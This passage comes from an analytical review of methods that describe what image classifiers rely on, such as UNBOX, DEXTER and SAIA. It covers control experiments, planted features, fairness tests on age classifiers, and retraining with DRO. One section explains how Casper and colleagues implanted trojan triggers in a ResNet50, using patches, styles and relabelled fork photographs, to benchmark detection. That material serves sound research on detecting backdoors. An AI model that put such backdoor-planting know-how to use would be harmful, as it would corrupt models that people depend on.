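Suppose that, for a class where the classifier uses the surroundings, an accurate list has an 80 percent chance of a low score and a failed search has a 90 percent chance. A low score then multiplies the odds that the list is accurate by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which barely changes them. A high score is also inconclusive, because a list that only repeats the class name would get one too. The agreement test is informative only if we already know what the classifier uses, which UNBOX is meant to reveal.

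The same reasoning must also apply to the competing methods. Carnemolla and colleagues treat CLIP-Dissect's low class-name score on ViT-B/16 as a possible weakness of methods based on internal units. But they report that ViT-B/16 relies on scenes and geometric patterns even more than ResNet50 does. If so, accurate descriptors should score low on ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect's list could be the more accurate one. There are other likely reasons for its low score, but without further evidence we can't attribute a low score to the classifier's bias when one method produces it and to the method's failure when another does.

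Separating the core from the spurious classes would be of limited help, because both explanations predict lower scores on the spurious classes. The class name alone often fails to produce recognisable pictures for those classes, so searches probably fail more often on them.

Haklay and colleagues settled the same choice with a new experiment. Earlier researchers had described one component of a language model as attending to the previous token, or word fragment, but the agent's description contradicted theirs. Haklay and colleagues examined the component on 150 new texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases, which cast doubt on the published description. The equivalent test for "space bar" would be to edit the key out of real photographs of keyboards and see whether the classifier's output changes.

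### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four controls would help show which parts of a descriptor list come from the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues ran versions of two of them for DEXTER. The similarity tests for UNBOX include only one control, a list of random words.

| Control | Reported for DEXTER | Reported for UNBOX |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptors guessed from the class name | yes, for activation scores | no |
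| A classifier with randomised weights | no | no |
| Same labels, different training images | yes, for face classifiers | no |
| A second generator | no | no |

**Guessed descriptors.** A researcher could ask gpt-oss-120b for five words likely to describe photographs labelled "snorkel", then score them against the caption keywords. These guesses would be a better baseline than random words, which are too easy to beat. If they scored as well as UNBOX's descriptors, then reaching that score would require no information from the classifier beyond the identity of the class. A stricter test would keep UNBOX's best word and have the language model guess the other four. If the score stayed the same, it would not be evidence that UNBOX's other four words came from the classifier.

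**Randomised weights.** *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) is an early example of this control, applied to explanations of single pictures. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies it to a method that alters a photograph towards a chosen class. With the trained network, a picture of a junco, a small bird, changed towards the intended bird. As more layers received random weights, the picture first changed towards seemingly random targets and then stopped changing.

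With UNBOX, a scrambled classifier might never give the target class a probability of 0.01, and the store of words would stay empty, which would be a good result. If the store did fill up, the language model would still write sensible scenes, and researchers could see how convincing a list looks when the classifier has learned nothing. They should randomise the whole network, because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only the upper layers leaves some properties of the network's activity mostly unchanged. Passing this control would not show that "sea" is a real cue, since the list could change for other reasons.

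**Different training images.** For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two face classifiers to tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on a balanced dataset and the other on a dataset with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER's reports mention these imbalances for the second classifier but not for the first, which is good evidence that the reports depend partly on the training data.

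They also contain claims that the gender imbalance doesn't explain. One report says that the generated pictures for the older group mostly show youthful features, and also mentions lighter skin. These could be real properties of the classifier, but they could also come from the generator, for example if it tends to draw young, light-skinned faces.

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared each report with one that the same captioning and reporting process had written from the training images, and found an average similarity of 0.90. But the two reports share a captioning model, a language model and a fixed structure, so they would be similar in any case. The paper lacks a comparison between each report and one written from the other classifier's training images. If that similarity were also 0.90, the score couldn't be used to tell the datasets apart.

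An auditor could check, with little extra work, whether a word's score depends on the image generator by keeping UNBOX's final five words and scoring 100 new pictures of each, made with a second generator. If a word fails with the second generator, its original score was probably due to the first. *LINE*, which uses a similar search that also works without gradients, analyzes how the choice of generator affects its results.

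Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence, because they may share the association. In Kolli and colleagues' study, a consistency score of 100 means that an attribute appeared in every picture in all three kinds of context. "Female" scored 100 for dancers in three of the four generators. It scored only 19.7 in FLUX.1, but FLUX.1 may still have produced mostly women, because the score divides the average frequency by one plus the range in percentage points. An average of 98.5 percent with a range of four points also gives 19.7. An auditor who replaced one of these generators with another would probably still get pictures of women.

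Editing the sea out of real photographs largely avoids this problem. *LINE* includes a similar check that uses an image-editing model to remove the named concept from pictures and measures how much the unit's response drops. But the editing model is also a generator, so the snorkel auditor would have to check that it hadn't removed the diver's mask along with the water.

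## Tests where the learned feature is known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the cues that an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses, so researchers can't directly check whether a list of descriptors is correct. They can instead build a classifier that depends on a feature they chose. For example, they could paste a green star onto a few hundred photographs of cellos, label these "snorkel" and train a classifier on them together with the usual photographs. If the classifier then labels almost any picture containing a green star as a snorkel, a good description of the snorkel class should include the star.

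The researchers still have to check that the classifier learned the feature. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, every training picture contained a vehicle that predicted the label perfectly, yet the networks made no use of it. To test for the star, the researchers can paste it onto new photographs and count how often the classifier's answer changes to "snorkel".

The researchers know in advance only the feature they planted. If a method returns "sea", the classifier may well use the sea too, so they can't count the word as a mistake. One solution is to train a second classifier on the same data without the stars and compare the method's descriptions of the two classifiers.

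Planted features are also easier to find than many natural ones. Researchers usually plant one feature at a time, choose one with a short name and make its effect strong. The leaf textures behind a howler monkey have no short name, occur alongside other cues and have a weaker effect. A method that misses a planted green star will probably miss subtler cues too, but finding the star doesn't show that it would find them.

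### Trojans in ImageNet classifiers

A trojan is a behavior planted in a network that makes it give an unexpected answer when a specific trigger is present. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 to test methods for explaining networks. They randomly chose each trojan's target class, which is the answer the trigger is meant to produce. A trojan's success rate is the percentage of validation photographs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

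| Kind of trojan | Example | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | a smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0 to 98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | an elephant-skin texture makes any picture "ice cream" | 82.0 to 100% |
| Object that is naturally in the picture | a fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8 to 42.8% |

The natural objects most resemble ordinary spurious cues. To plant the fork, Casper and colleagues used a detector to find training photographs with forks in them. They relabelled some of these as "cicada", changing about one in every 1,500 labels in the whole training set, and trained the network for two more passes over the data. With about 1,300 photographs in each of the 1,000 classes, this adds roughly 870 fork photographs to the 1,300 of real cicadas, so about 40 percent of the photographs labelled "cicada" would have shown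 a fork.

The fork is a useful test of both of UNBOX's claims because it is common in the class's training images and changes the classifier's output. A language model asked to describe photographs of cicadas would not mention a fork. Carnemolla and colleagues didn't test UNBOX on trojans, but its stopping rule suggests it could fail by ending the search soon after the prompt mentions the insect, before trying any forks. Researchers who try this test should therefore also run the search with insect names banned.

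Some of the trojans require a combination of cues. For example, a patch showing a strawberry makes the classifier label a red wolf "goose", but it shouldn't have this effect on other animals. For every red wolf they relabelled, Casper and colleagues also added a strawberry to a photograph from another class and kept its correct label, to make the trojan specific to red wolves. UNBOX's single-word test would probably miss this cue even if the search found the right prompt, because a picture of a strawberry alone doesn't trigger the trojan.

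Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained a trigger patch, and measured how well each heat map matched the patch's true position. Most of the methods barely outperformed a simple edge detector, if at all. In practice, an auditor would have even less information, since they wouldn't know which pictures contained a trigger.

A heat map also can't highlight a feature that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier for sheep and cows whose training photographs contained a planted red patch. The classifier mistook a sheep for a cow in a photograph without the patch, and Grad-CAM did not show why. Tracing the error to the most influential training photograph revealed the patch, but this requires the training data.

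Casper and colleagues then tested seven methods that generate pictures from scratch, as activation maximisation does. They measured how much the pictures helped people identify the trigger. The methods achieved more than the heat maps while using less information, but left much room for improvement. The best one used an image generator to search for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into many different pictures. Casper and colleagues caution that even a recognisable generated picture may affect the network through a hidden pattern rather than the thing people see in it. One of their new methods therefore pastes in pieces of real photographs.

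They say finding trojans is only one source of evidence about a method's usefulness. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so success at finding them may overstate how well a method would find natural cues.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later competition that used the same trojans. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers concluded that it was still hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a more recent contest that used time-series forecasting models instead of image models. Entrants had to identify the trigger, whereas those in early editions of TrojAI, another series of trojan competitions, mainly had to detect whether a model contained a trojan. A descriptor method faces the harder of these tasks because it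 has to name the feature.

Another approach is to have a program alter a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and then look at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example where the spurious cue is a watermark. The program makes the watermark more visible and leaves the relevant part of the picture alone, which suggests that the classifier uses the watermark. The paper warns that such a program can also produce changes that look like random noise and that a person can't interpret.

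### SAIA and its engineered models

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA looks for visual features that change how strongly a model responds to a given object. It works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the ImageNet photographs that get the highest scores and lists possible explanations.
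2. It tests these by generating new pictures or editing existing ones, such as changing the colour of a suit, and reading the model's scores.
3. When it is confident, it writes a description of the reliance.
4. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should get high scores if the description is correct and ten that should get low scores.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent receives the results and starts again.

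The agent can do this for up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3. SAIA uses only the model's scores, so the snorkel auditor could run it on a closed service.

SAIA starts with more guidance than UNBOX. It is given the name of the object, and its instructions list kinds of bias to look for, including settings and people's gender and age. The instructions also include the example of a classifier that responds more strongly to surfboards when they are on a beach. All these kinds of bias appear in the benchmark, so the test doesn't measure how well SAIA would do without these hints.

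The benchmark has 130 models, each consisting of two existing networks and a rule that combines them. Suppose the planted feature in a bus detector is the colour red. An object detector first checks the image for a bus. If it finds none, the model returns a low random score. If it finds one, a second network, SigLIP, which matches images with text as CLIP does, checks whether the image fits "a red bus". The model returns the object detector's full score if the image fits and a reduced score if it doesn't. For features such as a person's age, a face classifier replaces SigLIP.

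| Planted feature | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or material | buses that are red | 31 |
| Setting | dogs on a beach | 33 |
| State of the object | umbrellas that are open | 7 |
| Gender or age of a person | ties worn by men | 30 |
| The same, reversed | ties worn by women | 30 |

These numbers come from the published lists and add up to 131, one more than the stated total. The 18 kinds of reliance are on five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state, two genders and two age groups.

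With this design, the researchers know the rule exactly. However, no model learned to rely on its feature from photographs, so the benchmark can't test whether a description reveals anything about training data. Every planted feature also has a name, because SigLIP can't check for a feature without one. The benchmark therefore leaves out the cases where a method based on words is most likely to fail.

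### The strength of the planted feature

A setting called α, between zero and one, controls how much the score drops when the feature is absent. Li and colleagues write that the model multiplies the score by α, but also that a higher α means a stronger reliance. These statements conflict. Suppose the detector gives every bus a score of 0.80:

| α | Score for a blue bus, multiplying by α | Score for a blue bus, multiplying by 1 − α |
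|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The reported results fit a model that multiplies by 1 − α better than one that multiplies by α. If the model multiplied by α, a setting of 0.9 would barely distinguish blue buses from red ones, but Li and colleagues call 0.9 the harsh setting, and SAIA's descriptions did better there than at 0.5. The paper's appendix also reports that accuracy falls slightly for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. The appendix labels α = 1.0 as "no discount", which doesn't fit, but this is probably a mistake for α = 0.

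### Reliances that contradict expectations

The 30 reversed models guard against a language model guessing a plausible answer. An agent that knows only that the object is a tie might guess that the detector prefers men, which would be right for one tie model and wrong for the reversed one. The agent has to use the models' scores to get both right.

Li and colleagues tested how well a description predicts scores using 20 newly generated pictures, ten that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of pictures for which the prediction is correct, so random guessing would give about 0.5. They compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first describes what the highest-scoring photographs have in common. The second runs experiments but doesn't check its conclusion. The third runs ten agents like the second and keeps the description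 with the best predictiveness score.

SAIA did better than all three at both strengths, and its scores approached those of the true descriptions over the rounds. It also beat the best of ten agents, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more attempts. Scores for the reversed models were lower than for the usual gender and age models, but they also improved from round to round. The experiments therefore give SAIA some information that it couldn't have guessed. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations explain the remaining gap. The image generator may also contribute if it is worse at drawing unusual combinations.

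A description can get a high predictiveness score without naming the planted feature. Suppose a dog detector has a planted preference for dogs in the wilderness, and the description says "dogs near trees". Most generated pictures of dogs near trees would show the wilderness, and most without trees might show a room or a street, so the description would predict the detector's scores well.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the true one. For α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's in 59 to 62 percent of the comparisons, depending on the alternative. This is a modest advantage, since 50 percent would mean no difference.

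Ten further models each had two planted features, such as wooden benches and benches on a beach. The table shows how often the agents found both:

| The model gives its full score if | SAIA | Agent that doesn't check its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| both features are present | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| at least one is present | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The second case is hard because removing one feature has no effect while the other is present. If the agent experiments with wooden benches, moving them off the beach changes nothing, so it has to try a metal bench to discover that the beach matters. For this model, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. Natural classifiers may often rely on either of two features in this way. If either a breathing tube or the sea is enough for "snorkel", an auditor who removes only one at a time may miss both.

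The SAIA study also tests the image generator's influence directly. For a tie detector that preferred men, Li and colleagues changed "a person" in the agent's prompts to "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the planted preference every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. This makes sense, because an agent that sees only men can't compare them with women. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one detector, and SAIA's agent can edit pictures when the generator doesn't follow instructions, while UNBOX has no editing tool.

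Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two ordinary models whose learned features were not known in advance. According to SAIA, classrooms help CLIP recognise teachers, and crosswalks help YOLOv8, used here to detect objects in driving scenes, detect pedestrians. They checked the descriptions by comparing the models' average scores on real photographs with and without each feature. For teachers, the difference was 0.05 in generated pictures and 0.02 in real ones. For pedestrians, it was 0.21 in generated pictures and 0.42 in real ones. The direction was the same in all five cases they tested, but real photographs can differ in several ways at once. For example, a pedestrian on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera.

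### DEXTER's reports on age classifiers

The FairFace experiment planted a feature in the training data instead of the model's output. FairFace contains more than 100,000 face photographs, balanced across seven demographic groups. The two age classifiers described earlier, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many younger men and older women, both used ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50.

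For each class, DEXTER generated 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to that class. One copy of ChatGPT-4o mini wrote a caption for each picture, and another turned the captions into a report with a verdict on whether the class was biased. The table shows how similar each report was to one written from the training images, and the ratings from 1 to 5 that people and GPT-4 gave it.

| Class and training data | Similarity | Human rating | GPT-4 rating |
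|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29, too many men | 0.92 | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| 20–29, balanced | 0.85 | 3.89 | 4.80 |
| 50–59, too many women | 0.91 | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| 50–59, balanced | 0.91 | 3.88 | 4.19 |

The reports are less convincing than these ratings. The one on the younger class of the imbalanced classifier lists three possible biases: skin tone, idealised facial features and, last, gender, as a "slight focus" on men. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to pick gender. The report on the older class is clearer, with its "predominance of female subjects", but it also contains the claims about lighter skin and youthful features mentioned earlier.

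The instructions for ChatGPT's captions may explain some of the extra suspicions. They called for a person's ethnicity and age, so skin tone would come up in the captions whatever the classifier had learned. The remarks about gender are slightly better evidence, because the instructions didn't mention it.

The human ratings can't show that the reports reveal the imbalance, because the raters already knew about it. They read in the question that the classifier's training data contained too many men, and then rated whether the report accurately identified the gender bias. For the balanced classifier, they read that the researchers had removed the bias. A rater could give a high score to a report that mentioned gender anywhere. The raters also had little time to read carefully, since each judged 15 pairs of pictures and four reports, and wrote justifications for their answers, in ten minutes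 on average.

Carnemolla and colleagues say that GPT-4's ratings are statistically equivalent to the human ratings, within a margin of half a point. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the averages differ by almost half a point and the ratings for the balanced younger class differ by 0.91. GPT-4 also received the same instructions as the human raters, so its scores have the same weakness.

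A blind test would be easy to run. People would read the four reports without knowing which classifier each one described, then identify the reports on the classifier with imbalanced training data and describe the imbalance. They would probably sort the reports correctly, since both reports on the imbalanced classifier include concerns about bias and the other two mostly don't. But four reports on two classifiers are too few to rule out chance. A larger test could use dozens of classifiers with different imbalances, including some with too many women in the younger class.

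The similarity scores can't replace such a test because nobody compared each report with the other classifier's training data. It is also unclear how strongly the imbalanced classifier relied on gender, since the paper describes the imbalance only as an overrepresentation and reports no check of the classifier's behaviour. Carnemolla and colleagues could have tested both classifiers on young women and older men, because the imbalanced one should make more mistakes on these groups if it uses gender as a cue. They could also have counted the men and women in the 50 generated pictures for each class. If the pictures for the younger class showed 40 men for the imbalanced classifier and 25 for the balanced one, this would be better evidence than a report that mentions a slight focus.

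### Groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds and CelebA allow a more direct check of what the classifier learned. To link bird type with background in Waterbirds, researchers pasted most water birds onto water backgrounds and most land birds onto land backgrounds. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled for 40 attributes. The task is to tell blonde from non-blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men. This imbalance was already in the photographs, and researchers can measure it using the labels.

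Combining the class with the background or gender gives four groups in each dataset. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. If a classifier is 99 percent accurate on 95 percent of the photographs and 60 percent accurate on the rest, its average is still 97 percent. With ordinary training, the average accuracy on Waterbirds is 97.3 percent and the worst-group accuracy is 62.6 percent. On CelebA, the figures are 94.9 and 47.7 percent.

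These gaps are good evidence that the classifiers use the background and something related to gender, so a descriptor method should return words for these features. For water birds, DEXTER returned words such as "sea" and "harbor", and UNBOX returned "water". These words clearly name the expected background. For land birds, UNBOX returned "branch", which is less clear because a branch often appears on land but could also be a separate cue.

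For the blonde class in CelebA, DEXTER found the words "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Woman" and "girl" suggest gender, while "person" and "head" fit almost any photograph in the dataset. None of the four words refers to hair, although the label describes hair colour.

For these datasets, UNBOX's search started from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity" instead of a random object. The result therefore doesn't show that UNBOX would find the same words without this information. Carnemolla and colleagues argue, reasonably, that an auditor usually knows what a classifier is for.

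### Retraining with the recovered words

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the words by using them to train a better classifier. As described earlier, CLIP uses the words to sort the photographs into groups, such as land birds on water. The researchers then train a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which uses these groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs. DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

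minimise over w: max over g of L_g(w)

Here w stands for the network's weights and L_g(w) is the average loss in group g. A small group with many errors has little influence on an ordinary average, but it determines this maximum. The new classifier therefore has to learn to recognise land birds on water.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared the results with those of several earlier methods. B2T extracts keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases from low-confidence predictions. Correct-n-Contrast tries to reduce spurious correlations without producing words. The last row uses the true groups from the dataset's labels.

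| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| UNBOX | 88.6 | 90.01 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| B2T | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| LADDER | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| True groups | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, UNBOX's words raise worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA, but they lower average accuracy to about 91 percent on both. Random groups would be unlikely to produce such large gains, so the words must divide the photographs in a useful way.

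That is a weaker result than naming the cue, because CLIP divides the images and many different words would lead it to a similar division. "Boats" and "fish" might separate water from land about as well as "sea" does, even if the classifier ignored boats and fish. Even generic words can score well. DEXTER has the highest score on CelebA, although half its words there are "person" and "head".

The scores are also only a rough measure of how well a method recovered the groups. LADDER beats the results with the true groups by 2.5 points on Waterbirds, and DEXTER beats them by 1.3 points on CelebA, which couldn't happen if the scores measured recovery precisely. The results with the true groups vary by 1.3 to 1.5 points between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Correct-n-Contrast matches UNBOX on Waterbirds without using words, so high worst-group accuracy alone is not evidence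 of a good description.

Comparing the assigned groups with the true ones is more direct. In the DEXTER study, Carnemolla and colleagues did this and got F1-scores of 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other, almost the same as B2T. When they instead used the five most frequent words from a single search, the second class's score fell to 0.66. So the choice of words affects the groups, but the first class scored at least 0.98 with every list they tried.

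Only the search for words in DEXTER and UNBOX works without data, although the table in the UNBOX preprint marks both methods as needing none. CLIP has to sort the training photographs into groups, and DRO needs those photographs and their class labels to train the new classifier. These steps are possible for the company that owns the snorkel classifier but not for the auditor.

Anyone who knows the class names "waterbird" and "landbird" could guess the words "water" and "land". Sorting the photographs by these words and retraining would show how much the search improves on guessing.

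A reversed version of Waterbirds would be an even better test. Researchers could paste most of the water birds onto forests and most of the land birds onto lakes, train a classifier and confirm that it makes more mistakes on ducks in water. They would then run UNBOX on the original and reversed classifiers. If the descriptors for water birds changed from "water" to "forest", the change would have to come from the classifier, because both searches would use the same language model and image generator.
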